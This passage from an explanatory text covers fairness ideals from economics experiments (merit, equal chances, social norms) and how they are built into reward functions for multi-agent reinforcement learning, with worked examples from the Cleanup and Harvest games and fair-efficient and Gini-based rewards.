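so the player keeps the fair amount plus a fixed fraction of the total, up to a maximum of everything. At the median of the estimated fairness weights, this fraction is about 13 percent, or 130 in the example. A strict egalitarian with that weight would keep 630 in either player's position. A libertarian would keep 330 as A and 930 as B, and a liberal egalitarian 463 as A and 797 as B. Because the squared distance is divided by the total, multiplying every payoff by ten leaves these proportions unchanged, which was not true of the simple squared penalty on payoff gaps.

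The average offer was 27 percent of the total, but the experimenters could not tell from an average which ideal people hold. The fair offers from the two players in a game add up to the whole income under any of the three ideals, so the average fair offer is always half. The experimenters also could not classify individual students, because 75 of the 96 offered less than was fair under any of the ideals. They estimated the percentages in the table from how offers changed with investments and rates of return. The standard errors for the two larger groups are about nine percentage points, so there may well be as many liberal egalitarians as strict egalitarians. But the model fit clearly worse when any of the three ideals was left out.

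Most players do not seem to have adopted whichever ideal paid them best at the time. When the ideals required different splits, choosing the most profitable one would have justified an average share of 59 percent instead of 50. Yet players asked for 73 percent of the total in those situations and 71 percent when all three ideals required an equal split, a difference that was not statistically significant.

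The design has a weakness as a test of merit. Of the 96 students, 85 invested the full 300 kroner. About half of these put 200 into the first game and 100 into the second, and the rest did the reverse. A partner who had invested only 100 in one game had therefore usually invested 200 in the other, and was no less willing to invest overall. Players might care more about a difference in hours worked or effort made. The results still show that aversion to unequal incomes does not describe what over half of the group considered fair.

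### Recording contributions and choosing an ideal

A strict egalitarian agent needs to know only the total and the number of players. A libertarian agent also needs to know what each player produced, which may be undefined in a joint task, as when two robots carry a table that neither could lift alone. A liberal egalitarian agent needs a record of each player's choices and circumstances, and a decision about which is which. The experimenters settled this by assigning the rates of return at random. Outside the laboratory, a high rate of return might come from talent, schooling or years of practice, and people disagree about how much of that is luck.

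Different fairness ideals can also lead an agent to choose the same final payoffs. If A invests 100 at a return of 4 and B invests 200 at a return of 2, each produces 400. Strict egalitarians and libertarians both divide the 800 equally, while liberal egalitarians give A 267 and B 533. A programmer who tested an agent only in cases like this could not tell whether it was dividing the money equally or letting each person keep what they earned.

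The percentages also do not determine which ideal a reward should contain. In the first example, the largest group favours giving A 500. If the participants voted between pairs of options, each choosing the one closer to their own ideal, 333 would beat 500 by 56.5 percent to 43.5, and beat 200 by a wider margin. Averaging the three ideals, weighted by their estimated support, gives A 381, which none of the groups considers fair. The reward therefore depends on how people's views are combined, even when everybody agrees on the facts and the estimates.

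It also matters whose views go into the calculation. In *Cutthroat Capitalism versus Cuddly Socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden (2020) studied American and Norwegian spectators, who divided money between other people and had nothing to gain from the decision. Both groups made their choices in identical environments. The 2016 working paper describes both samples as nationally representative, which makes them better evidence about a population than 96 business students are. Americans and Norwegians differed significantly in their views of fairness, but not in how much importance they gave to efficiency.

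Spectators avoid one difficulty with the dictator game, where a low offer may come from selfishness or from a belief that the dictator deserves more. An agent that divides resources between other people is also more like a spectator than a dictator. But a developer who takes a reward from spectators in one country and uses it in the other would also carry over the first country's view of entitlement. Somebody would still have to decide whether the agent should follow the views of its developer, its users or the people who receive the money.

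### A fair draw in place of a fair split

Some prizes cannot be divided. Saito (2013), in *Social Preferences under Risk*, gives the example of two brothers who like to share everything. One of them finds a single ticket to the Super Bowl and can either go secretly or suggest that they flip a coin for it. The coin flip would give them equal chances, but one brother would still end up with nothing.

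Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels (2005), in *Fair Procedures*, tested whether people accept a fair draw as a substitute for a fair outcome. They concluded that fairness of procedure is distinct from fairness of allocation, although the two are linked. In one game described in the working paper, *Fair procedures. Evidence from games involving lotteries* (2006), the players prefer different outcomes, and one proposes an outcome that the other can reject. Adding an unbiased draw to the possible proposals led to a pattern of acceptances and rejections similar to the one seen when an even split was added.

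In the second game, chance selected the offer, and people accepted an unequal outcome more readily when the draw was unbiased than when it was biased. In an invented example, one device is equally likely to offer a responder 2 or 8 out of 10, while another offers 2 nine times in ten. When either device offers 2, the payoffs are the same and no proposer has chosen them, so neither a penalty on unequal payoffs nor a judgement of the proposer's intentions distinguishes the two cases. Bolton and colleagues found that none of the models of fairness and reciprocity current at the time captured their results. They could extend the share model to fit, but only after seeing the data, which is weaker support than a successful prediction.

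Saito's model adds equality of chances to the Fehr-Schmidt function. It calculates utility once from the payoffs that each player expects before the draw, and once by averaging the utilities of the possible outcomes after it. The value of a lottery is a mixture of the two:

$$V = \delta\,U(\text{expected payoffs}) + (1-\delta)\,(\text{expected value of } U)$$

The weight $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the importance of equality before the draw.

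Two players flip a coin for a prize worth 10, and each has an envy parameter of 1 and a guilt parameter of 0.5. A player's utility is 10 − 5 = 5 after a win and 0 − 10 = −10 after a loss, for an average of −2.5. Before the flip, both players have an expected payoff of 5, so there is no inequality and the utility of the expected payoffs is 5. The value of the flip therefore lies between −2.5 and 5, depending on $\delta$. At $\delta = 0.6$, it is 3 − 1 = 2.

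Destroying the prize is worth 0. A player who cares only about equality after the draw would rather destroy the prize than flip a coin for it, and one whose $\delta$ is above a third would rather flip. Keeping the prize is worth 5, so this particular player never strictly prefers the flip to keeping it. Saito shows that a player who is more envious than guilty will share the chance equally if

$$\delta \geq \frac{1 + \alpha - \beta}{\alpha + \beta}$$

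With the numbers above, the right-hand side is exactly 1. For any $\beta$ below 0.5 it is more than 1, so no weight on equal chances is enough to make the player flip. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.6$ it is 0.875. Raising $\alpha$ to 2 increases it to about 0.92, because losing hurts a more envious player more and makes them less willing to flip.

Some people choose to randomise. Saito cites an experiment in which Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni offered 60 people a choice between receiving one euro, donating it to the Red Cross, and letting chance decide with equal odds. A quarter of them chose chance. A player who values the draw only by the average utility of its outcomes can never strictly prefer it to both options, because the average of two numbers is never above the larger one. Such a player could still randomise between equally good options, and with one euro at stake, some participants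 may have had little preference.

One can also argue against caring only about expected payoffs. Compare the coin flip for one prize with a flip that gives both players 10 on heads and nothing on tails. Each player expects 5 in both lotteries, so a player with $\delta = 1$ is indifferent between them, even though the second never leaves one player ahead of the other. In Saito's model, the second lottery has a value of 5 whatever $\delta$ is, and a player with $\delta$ below 1 prefers it to the first.

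### Odds in the reward calculation

A learning agent normally receives its reward after the coin has landed, and training averages those rewards over many episodes. If the programmer applies the Fehr-Schmidt function to each result, the agent learns that the flip is worth −2.5, which is the same as setting $\delta$ to zero. To reward equal chances, the code must also use the probabilities at the time of the decision. These can't be recovered from a log of payoffs, because it would show the same (10, 0) whether the agent had won a fair flip or kept the prize.

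The agent must also remember the draw after it has happened. Take an agent with $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.6$ and $\delta = 1$, for which a flip is worth 5 and keeping the prize is worth 4. It flips the coin and wins. If it applies the formula again, the values are unchanged, so it flips again. As long as the rules allow this, it will continue until it loses, so the other player will always get the prize. An agent that judged the whole procedure from the start would flip once and accept the result. Responders who accept an unequal offer from a fair draw also seem to take into account odds that no longer affect their payoff.

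Someone has to choose $\delta$, and Saito suggests a way to measure it. Suppose one person gets nothing while a coin flip decides whether another gains or loses a dollar. Both people's expected payoffs are zero, but the outcome will be unequal either way. The experimenter finds the certain loss, equal for both people, that the first person considers as bad as the coin flip. If $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$ and that loss is 30 cents each, $\delta$ is 0.6.

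This measurement assumes that equal chances are fair. If A and B had produced an indivisible prize with the investments in the earlier example, a liberal egalitarian might want A to have a one-in-three chance of winning it. The programmer therefore needs an ideal of merit even to decide what counts as an unbiased draw.

### Measuring what people consider appropriate

An agent can also judge the action itself by the standards of a particular group. Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (2013), define a social norm as a collective judgement about how appropriate each available action is. They write the utility of an action $a$ as

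$$u(a) = v(x(a)) + c\,N(a)$$

where $x(a)$ is the player's payoff, $v$ is the value of that money to the player, and $N(a)$ is the appropriateness of the action on a scale from −1 to 1. The weight $c$ determines how much the player cares about acting appropriately.

To measure $N$, Krupka and Weber asked people to read about someone else's choice and rate every possible action as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. They then drew one action at random and paid an extra 5 or 10 dollars to each rater whose answer for that action was the most common in the session. A rater who wants this money should give the answer that others are likely to give, even if it differs from their own opinion. Krupka and Weber scored the four answers as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged the raters' scores for each action.

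They used this method on two versions of the dictator game with the same possible payoffs. In the standard version, the dictator starts with $10 and may give any of it to the other player. In the other version, both players start with $5 and the dictator may give or take up to $5. Each of the 199 participants rated one version.

| Final payoffs (dictator, other) | Average rating, standard version | Average rating, version with taking |
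|---|---|---|
| $10, $0 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | −0.64 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | −0.44 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | −0.16 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| $0, $10 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Raters considered the equal split the most appropriate action in both versions. They rated unequal splits less appropriate when the dictator reached them by taking, and the differences for the four splits from $9 to $6 were highly significant. The averages can also hide disagreement. Giving away all ten dollars had an average rating of 0.18 in the standard version, but 43 percent of raters called it very appropriate and 26 percent very inappropriate.

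If the value of money is the number of dollars, a dictator in the standard version gets $10 - 0.80c$ from keeping everything and $5 + 0.87c$ from an equal split. The split is better if $c$ is above 2.99 in the standard version, or above 2.73 in the version with taking. A dictator with $c = 2.85$ therefore keeps everything in the first version and leaves each player with $5 in the second. A function of final payoffs alone could not produce this change, since both versions offer the same eleven outcomes.

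With these ratings and this simple value of money, the formula never makes an intermediate gift the best choice. The straight-line penalty on gaps has the same defect. Krupka and Weber allow for random variation in choices when they fit the model to behaviour, and predict a shift in the whole distribution. More people should choose the equal split in the version with taking. Those who don't should be more likely to take everything, because the rating for ending up with all $10 is closer to the ratings for the four splits from $9 to $6 than in the standard version.

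Krupka and Weber tested the ratings against the choices of a separate group of people and against earlier experiments. They report that concern for money and for the measured norms predicts how behaviour changes between versions of the dictator game. People were willing to give up roughly $5 to act appropriately instead of inappropriately, and this amount was fairly constant across experiments. This is useful to a reward designer because a weight estimated in one version had some predictive value in others. But all the experiments used variants of the dictator game, so the $5 figure may not apply to punishing a free rider or dividing a salary budget.

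### Adding an option to take

In separate experiments, John List (2007) and Nicholas Bardsley (2008) changed the dictator game so that dictators could take money from the other player as well as give it. Dictators were less generous than in the ordinary game.

This is hard to explain with a fixed concern for final payoffs. Someone who gives away $2 when they could have kept everything prefers giving $2 to giving nothing. Adding the option to take a dollar changes neither outcome, so it should not make them switch to giving nothing. They might take the dollar instead, but only if they preferred that to giving $2. If their favourite division is between keeping everything and an equal split, taking would move them further from it.

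A norm term can explain why a dictator stops giving when an option to take is added, because the new option can change the ratings of the old ones. Suppose that keeping all ten dollars has a rating of −0.80 in the ordinary game, as Krupka and Weber measured, and an equal split has a rating of 0.87. A dictator who weights these ratings by $c = 4$ chooses the split, which is worth about 8.5, over keeping everything, which is worth 6.8. Now add the option to take a dollar, with an invented rating of −1, and suppose that the comparison raises the rating of keeping everything to −0.2. Taking is worth 11 − 4 = 7, the split is still worth about 8.5, and keeping everything is now worth 9.2. The dictator now gives nothing, even though taking the dollar is worth the least of the three options.

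Krupka and Weber also measured norms for List's game, and include it among the experiments whose variation their model helps to explain. The options a dictator leaves unchosen matter because they change how appropriate the dictator's own action looks. In reciprocity, unchosen options help a player to judge somebody else's intentions, but a dictator has nobody else's intentions to judge.

The code for a norm-based reward therefore needs a description of the action, the starting position and the full list of alternatives, along with ratings for that particular situation. The final split is not enough, because a split of 8 and 2 is rated −0.44 if the agent gave $2 and −0.67 if it took $3. Supplying all of this is manageable in a game with eleven actions. An agent with thousands of possible actions would need a model that predicts how people would rate them, and the model's errors would carry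 over into the reward.

The choice of raters is partly a technical question and partly a political one. *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games* (Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton, 2014) collected ratings of dictator game giving from dictators, recipients and disinterested third parties, and found that the ratings did not depend on the rater's role. This suggests that people with a stake in the answer do not bias the measured norm in their own favour, but the norm may still differ between groups. In *When in Rome* (Krupka, Weber and colleagues, 2022), people born in the United States and people born elsewhere rated tipping and punctuality, where customs differ between countries, and the experimenters varied whose answers the raters were paid to match. The payment rule therefore determines whose norm is measured, and whoever designs it has to choose a group.

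The method also pays people for predicting one another's answers, whether or not those answers are just. If a group generally considers it appropriate to pay some workers less for the same work, accurate raters will report that, and an agent with this norm term will be rewarded for following the custom.

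## From a single decision to rewards over time

The fairness functions described so far each apply to a single decision or division of money. A learning agent may act a thousand times in an episode and receives a reward after every action, so its programmer must also decide over what period to compare payoffs. Applying the function to each step separately is simplest, but it penalises agents for taking turns.

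Suppose two agents take turns earning a point, so that at each step one earns 1 and the other 0. Both have an envy parameter of 1 and a guilt parameter of 0.5. When an agent earns the point, the guilt term subtracts 0.5, leaving a reward of 0.5. At the next step it earns nothing while the other agent earns 1, so its reward is −1. Its average reward is −0.25 per step. If neither agent did anything, the average would be 0, so the reward is higher for idleness than for taking turns, which most people would call fair.

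Applying the function once, to the totals at the end of the episode, removes this problem. After ten steps each agent has 5, so there is no gap and the utility is 5, or 0.5 per step. But the agent gets no signal about unfairness until the episode is over, and the learning algorithm has to determine which of many earlier actions caused any unfairness.

### Comparing decaying sums

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took a middle course. For each agent $j$, they kept a running sum of rewards that shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step before the new reward is added:

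$$e_j^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$$

Here $r_j^t$ is the agent's reward at step $t$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $\lambda$ is a second number that the programmer chooses. The product $\gamma\lambda$ sets how quickly the sum forgets. The reward for agent $i$ is then

$$u_i^t = r_i^t - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_j^t - e_i^t,\,0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(e_i^t - e_j^t,\,0)$$

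where $N$ is the number of agents. This is the one-shot function with the decaying sums in place of payoffs inside the gaps. The first term is still the reward of the current step.

In the alternating case with $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$, the sums settle at about 10.26 for the agent that has just earned a point and 9.74 for the other, so the gap is 0.51 instead of 1. One agent gets 1 − 0.26 = 0.74 and the other gets −0.51, for an average of about 0.12 per step. Taking turns is now better than doing nothing, but worth much less than the 0.5 from comparing totals. Slower forgetting cannot raise the average above 0.125, because each agent is still penalised at every step for being briefly ahead or behind.

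The decaying sums also change the meaning of the weights. A point that puts an agent ahead of everyone stays in its sum and reduces its reward at every later step. If the others don't catch up, the total penalty is $\beta(1 + 0.95 + 0.95^2 + \dots)$, which is $20\beta$. A guilt parameter of 0.05 is enough to cancel the value of the point, and a value of 0.5 copied from a one-shot experiment would give a penalty of ten points for earning one.

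### Cleanup and Harvest

Hughes and colleagues tested this reward in two video-game-like social dilemmas, which McKee and colleagues later used in their work on social value orientation. Five agents move around a grid, each seeing only its surroundings, and earn 1 point for every apple they collect. They can also punish one another with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target.

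In Cleanup, apples grow in a field that depends on a separate body of water. Waste builds up in the water and slows their growth, and above a certain level no apples grow. Each episode starts just past that level, so the agents can't eat until one of them cleans the water. Cleaning earns no reward, and an agent does better by waiting in the field while others clean.

In Harvest, an apple can grow back only if other apples are nearby. The chance of regrowth at each step is 5 percent with three or more apples within two squares, 2 percent with two, and 0.5 percent with one. If the agents pick every apple in a patch, it stays bare for the rest of the 1,000-step episode. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but they all end up worse off if everyone does.

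To check that these games were social dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues trained some agents that had to cooperate and others that had to defect, and compared their payoffs in groups with different numbers of cooperators. In both games, everyone did better when all cooperated than when nobody did, but a defector could earn more than a cooperator in the same group. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) reports the same payoff structure for people playing Cleanup, and *OpenSocialJax* (2026) reports it for language-model agents in a variant of the game, where each agent is prompted to care either about the group or only about its own score.

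Agents rewarded only for their own apples and fines failed to reach good outcomes for the group in either game. Hughes and colleagues tried different weights for the fairness terms and found that an envy parameter of 5 and a guilt parameter of 0.05 worked best. When they studied envy and guilt separately, each helped in a different game.

### Guilt in Cleanup and envy in Harvest

In Cleanup, groups of five agents with the guilt term learned to keep the apples growing, with two of them consistently removing large amounts of waste. The guilt term penalizes an agent that gets ahead by eating while others clean. The agent soon learns by trial and error that cleaning shrinks the penalty, because the others then have more apples to eat. Envy didn't help, because an envious agent can fine those who are ahead, but fining them doesn't make cleaning more attractive.

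Guilt worked only when a large proportion of the group had it. A simplified version of the argument that Hughes and colleagues give for large groups suggests why. Let $d$ be the short-term payoff from defecting, $c$ the lower payoff from cooperating, and $x$ the proportion of agents that cooperate. The average payoff is $d - (d-c)x$, so a defector is ahead of the average by $(d-c)x$. With a weight of $\beta$ on this lead, defecting is worth

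$$d - \beta(d-c)x$$

and cooperating is better only if $\beta x > 1$. If $\beta$ is 1.5, at least two thirds of the group must already be cooperating. An agent surrounded by defectors has no lead to feel guilty about, so its guilt term has no effect. The condition also requires a weight above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for a single decision. With decaying sums, a much smaller weight can have this effect because the agent pays for the same lead many times.

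Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that the need for a mostly guilty group also makes these agents easy to exploit. An agent with only a guilt term receives no penalty when a selfish agent gets ahead of it, so it has no reason to retaliate and may go on cleaning while the other eats.

In Harvest, guilt produced only a small improvement. The agents have to leave certain apples unpicked, but the guilt penalty is a noisy guide to which ones, because whether an agent is ahead at a given moment depends on an arrangement of apples that changes quickly. Envy had a much larger effect, and one envious agent among five was enough to sustain the supply of apples.

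The reason is the fining beam. Suppose an agent with $\alpha = 5$ is 10 points behind one other agent and level with the remaining three. Envy lowers its reward by 12.5 at every step. If it fines the leader, it loses 1 point and falls 1 point behind the other three, which adds 3.75 of envy. But the leader drops far behind it, so the original 12.5 of envy disappears. Its reward for the step is −4.75 instead of −12.5. One agent can do this to anyone who picks too fast, so the others learn to hold back even without a fairness term of their own, whereas guilt restrains only the agent that has it.

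Envy protected the apples, but the group lost a large amount of its reward to fines, each of which took a total of 51 points from the two agents involved. A programmer who counted only the apples eaten would miss most of this loss. Hughes and colleagues compare it with human punishment in laboratory games, which can also be wasteful.

When Hughes and colleagues delayed the fairness term until some time after the events that caused it, its benefit disappeared in both games. The damage from neglecting the river or stripping a patch builds up slowly, and a learning algorithm has trouble connecting a later loss with an earlier action. A lead over the other agents appears immediately, so the penalty for it acts as an early warning. Part of the improvement therefore came from making the task easier to learn, and a different signal with the same timing might have worked just as well.

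Agents trained with the same reward reproduced some familiar laboratory behaviour. In a two-player version of the dictator game, one agent could press a button that sent its uneaten apples to the other. Selfish agents never pressed it, while guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though this could only reduce their own supply. In another game, envious agents removed a richer agent's apples even though they gained none themselves.

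### Later tests and extensions

Some later studies use "inequity aversion" as a baseline but describe it without the comparison of decaying sums. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) describes agents that lose utility when others earned more or less than they did at the previous time step. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (Jiang and Lu, 2019) uses the weights of 5 and 0.05 but writes the penalty in terms of the rewards at the current step.

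The difference matters in one of Jiang and Lu's tests, where four agents share a resource that only one can use at a time. The user earns 1 and the others earn nothing. Under the formula as they write it, the user gets 0.95 and each of the others gets −1.67, regardless of who used the resource before. An agent therefore has a strong reason not to hand it over. With decaying sums, an agent that had used the resource for a long time would still be ahead after leaving it and would incur no envy penalty at first. Their inequity-averse agents used the resource 72 percent of the time and shared it unequally, but this result is weak evidence about the method Hughes and colleagues proposed.

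Another difficulty is that a decaying sum counts only what an agent has already earned. An agent that has just spent fifty steps cleaning looks worse off than its neighbours, even if it is about to eat the apples that will now grow. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, add an estimate of future reward to each agent's sum. They also remove the need to observe other agents' rewards. Each agent learns a model that predicts its own reward from what it sees and does, then applies it to the other agents' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place.

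In Cleanup, inequity-averse agents using these estimates produced more than agents that could see the true rewards, and their worst-off agent received more than twice as much. The method did less well in Mohamed and colleagues' version of Harvest, where the agents that could see the true rewards had the highest collective return, although almost all of the extra went to one agent. Mohamed and colleagues attribute part of the weakness to the large penalty for being hit by the beam, which dominated the learned model. The method also assumes that agents value the same events equally. If they don't, an agent is estimating the reward it would get in another's position, which may be quite different from the reward the other agent gets.

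Mohamed and colleagues report that the most productive settings often left one agent with almost nothing, because some agent has to do the job that carries a penalty and the rules don't specify which. They therefore gave agents a record of everyone's estimated returns, which carries over between episodes and reduces the value of further gains to an agent that has been ahead. In a game where some agents must take a penalty to pull a lever so that others can leave a room, the agents then shared that role instead of always leaving it to the same ones.

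All of this assumes that the agents have similar opportunities. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how comparing raw rewards fails when opportunities differ. In its example, two prisoners can each cooperate with or betray the other, and the second has a previous conviction that adds five years to any sentence. If the second betrays the first, the first serves three years and the second serves five. An inequity-averse first prisoner would feel guilty for being two years better off, even though the second betrayed him.

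Demir and colleagues solve this by placing each agent's decaying sum on a scale from its own lowest value so far to its own highest. In the example, this puts the betrayer at the top of its range and the victim at the bottom. In their games with unequal agents, this method led to cooperation sooner than existing methods did. But rescaling also hides permanent inequality. An agent that has never had more than two apples counts as fully satisfied when it has two, even if its neighbour regularly has twenty. Whether this is fair depends on whether the neighbour is entitled to the better position.

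### Each step, the realised return or the expected return

A programmer can compare agents' payoffs at each step, the totals they actually received, or the totals they could expect before the episode began. Suppose ten points become available one at a time, and two agents can divide every point, take turns, or flip a coin once and give the winner all ten. The table gives each agent's average utility from the one-shot function, with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$.

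| Arrangement | Function applied at each step | Applied to the realised return | Applied to the expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divide every point | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Take turns | −2.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Flip once, winner takes all | −2.5 | −2.5 | 5 |

The last two columns differ only for the coin flip, where the choice is between equality after the flip and equality before it, as in Saito's model.

Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, use the expected return. Their setting has one agent that makes decisions for several users, such as a traffic-light controller serving several roads. They sort the users' expected returns from lowest to highest and take a weighted sum:

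$$\text{GGF}(v) = w_1 v_{(1)} + w_2 v_{(2)} + \dots + w_n v_{(n)}, \qquad w_1 > w_2 > \dots > w_n > 0$$

This is the generalised Gini welfare function, where $v_{(1)}$ is the return of the worst-off user and $v_{(n)}$ that of the best-off. The score rises when any user's return increases, and swapping two users' returns leaves it unchanged. It also rises when some return moves from a better-off user to a worse-off one, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their order. With nearly equal weights, the function approaches the average return, and with almost all the weight on $w_1$, it approaches the minimum return.

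With three users and weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, each half the one before, the outcomes (6, 6, 6), (12, 8, 5) and (20, 7, 3) from the earlier comparison of welfare functions score 6, 6.86 and 6.57. The function ranks the middle outcome highest, as the product did, but unlike the product it also works with zero and negative returns. The AI Economist's tax planner used a similar function, with weights in the ratio 3:2:1:0 for four workers.

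Because the score uses expected returns, the best policy may be random. If a single prize worth 10 must go to one of two users and the weights are 2/3 and 1/3, always giving it to the same user scores 3.33. Flipping a coin gives each user an expected return of 5 and scores 5.

The best policy can also change partway through an episode. Suppose user A automatically receives 4 points at the first step, after which the agent can give 3 points to each user or 6 to user B alone. Over the whole episode, the totals for A and B are (7, 3) or (4, 6), which score 4.33 and 4.67, so the agent should plan to give 6 to B. If it reconsiders after the first step and counts only future points, it compares (3, 3) with (0, 6), which score 3 and 2, and switches to equal shares. Siddique and colleagues point out that the usual method of solving such problems, working backwards from the end, therefore fails. The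 conflict disappears if the objective is the long-run average reward, since a few early points then make no difference.

The learning algorithm can also change which kind of fairness the agent pursues. Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard algorithms. Two of them adjust a random policy directly and aim to maximise the score of the expected returns, which is 5 for the coin flip. The third estimates the value of each action. Because the exact calculation is too difficult, in practice it aims to maximise the expected score of the returns, which is 3.33 for the coin flip. Two programmers who use the same fairness formula but different algorithms could therefore train agents that value a fair draw differently.

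The adapted algorithms produced more even results than the originals in simulations of wildlife conservation, traffic lights and a data centre. In the conservation task, the original algorithms achieved a higher combined density of sea otters and abalone, while the adapted ones kept the two densities closer together and the lower one higher. This result depends on how the researchers scaled the densities, because the function can only compare them in a common unit. In the traffic task, the adapted algorithms made the average wait somewhat longer but spread waiting time more evenly across the roads.

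Other objectives of this type use different welfare functions. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applies the minimum, the generalised Gini function and the product to expected returns, and argues for the product. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the generalised Gini function.

### The fair-efficient reward

Jiang and Lu instead gave every agent its own reward based on the realised averages. If $u_i$ is agent $i$'s average task reward so far and $\bar u$ is the average of this figure across all agents, the fair-efficient reward is

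$$\hat r_i = \frac{\bar u / c}{\epsilon + \left|u_i/\bar u - 1\right|}$$

where $c$ is the largest reward an agent can earn in one step and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number, 0.1 in their experiments. The numerator rises as the group earns more, and the denominator grows as the agent moves away from the group average in either direction.

In the game with four agents and one resource, constant use gives $\bar u = 0.25$. An agent exactly at the average gets 0.25/0.1 = 2.5, and one that is 20 percent above or below it gets 0.25/0.3 = 0.83. If the agents share equally but leave the resource idle half the time, each gets 1.25. Equal sharing therefore earns less when the resource is left idle, which was not true under the per-step penalty. Taking turns reduces the reward only slightly, because the difference between agents' averages becomes very small after many steps.

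Jiang and Lu prove that if all agents learn the best policies for this reward over an unlimited period, they will use the resources fully and share them equally. In practice, a single policy had trouble learning to do both, so they trained a controller that chooses among several policies every 25 or 50 steps. One policy pursues the task reward and the others learn a variety of behaviours. The table shows the results for the shared resource. The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation of the agents' averages divided by their mean, so a lower number means more equal shares.

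| Reward | Resource in use (percent) | Coefficient of variation | Average reward of worst-off agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 96 | 1.57 | 0 |
| Per-step inequity aversion | 72 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Group average | 84 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Group minimum | 47 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Fair-efficient, single policy | 57 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Fair-efficient, with controller | 90 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

The fair-efficient reward made shares more equal with or without the controller, but resource use was high only with the controller. Adding the same controller to the agents that maximised the group minimum raised their resource use from 47 to 62 percent, so a good part of the result is due to the design of the learner.

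In a second game, agents that caught more prey became larger and faster, which let early winners take nearly everything. The fair-efficient agents caught slightly more in total than selfish ones (830 against 791) and shared it almost equally. In a third game, each product needed one part from each of five agents, so surplus parts from a fast worker were useless. The fair-efficient agents made 48 products, against 19 for selfish agents. Fairness didn't reduce total output in these two games, partly because the rules made inequality inefficient.

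An agent needs only its own average and the group's to compute this reward, and Jiang and Lu showed that agents can estimate the group average by exchanging figures with their neighbours. The formula requires a positive average, and it treats equal averages as fair regardless of what each agent needs or has done. The reward also becomes less sensitive over time. After 1,000 steps, one more point changes an agent's average by only a thousandth of a point, so an agent loses very little reward by taking a few turns that belong to others.

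### Fairness that depends on history

In all of these examples, the fair action depends on what has happened before. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with two plans for delivering 80,000 doses of vaccine to two countries. In the first plan, country A receives 20,000 doses a month for two months, and then country B does. In the second, each country receives 10,000 a month for four months. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under either plan, but under the first, people in country B wait two months longer for their first dose.

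The two plans score the same if fairness is assessed only at the end, so Alamdari and colleagues also define fairness at regular intervals, at every step, and at chosen events, such as the delivery of each million doses. Adding up the smaller country's running total (in thousands) for each of the four months gives the first plan 0 + 0 + 20 + 40 = 60 and the second 10 + 20 + 30 + 40 = 100. The programmer has to choose how often to check fairness as well as what to measure.

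The agent also needs a memory. Suppose a server has one doughnut and two customers are waiting. If the server knows only who is at the counter, it can't tell who got the previous doughnut. Alamdari and colleagues add a tally of past doughnuts to what the agent observes, so an ordinary learning algorithm can treat fairness like any other reward. Hughes and colleagues similarly let each agent see everyone's decaying sum. Without this information, an agent could receive different rewards for the same action in what looked like the same situation.

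A tally makes learning slower, because the agent has to learn what to do for every combination of past totals. Alamdari and colleagues reduce the problem by reusing experience. When the tally is 3 and 2 and the server gives a customer a doughnut, the program also calculates what the reward would have been if the tally had been 1 and 4, and trains on both. In simulations of a doughnut shop with five customers and a bank lending to two groups, this method produced fairer results than the other learning methods that had a memory.

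Full tallies cause more problems in long episodes. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) trained an agent that gave one resource each to two of ten recipients at every step. Two particular recipients usually gained more from a resource than the others did. With full tallies in memory, the agent learned to share fairly in episodes of up to about 500 steps, but at 10,000 steps it did no better than an agent with no memory. The tallies grow without limit, so the agent keeps encountering values it rarely or never saw in training.

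Agents with decaying sums kept learning at every length tested. These sums have the same form as those of Hughes and colleagues, and they cannot exceed the largest single reward divided by one minus the decay factor. With a decay factor of 0.95, the limit is 20 times the largest reward, and a payoff loses half its weight in 13.5 steps. The best decay factor depended on the welfare function. A factor of 0.9 was enough when the agent maximised the product of the recipients' sums, since a gain to anyone changes the product. When the agent maximised the minimum, which changes only when the worst-off recipient gains, it needed the longer memory that a factor of 0.99 provides.

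Kumar and Yeoh also give a moral argument for forgetting past rewards. Suppose Alice is the only recipient for ten steps and then Bob arrives. An agent that keeps a full tally may give Bob everything until he catches up, although Alice took nothing from him. With a decaying sum, Alice's early gains count for less over time. But they would fade just as quickly if Bob had been there all along and the agent had refused to give him anything. At a decay factor of 0.95, a reward from 100 steps ago has less than one percent of its original weight.

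## How a fairness reward can produce wasteful or unfair behaviour

An agent can learn to destroy value or treat people unfairly even when its programmer has decided how far back it should look, given it the memory to do so and coded the reward formula correctly. This happens most easily when the reward counts equal payoffs as fair whatever their size.

### Equality by destruction

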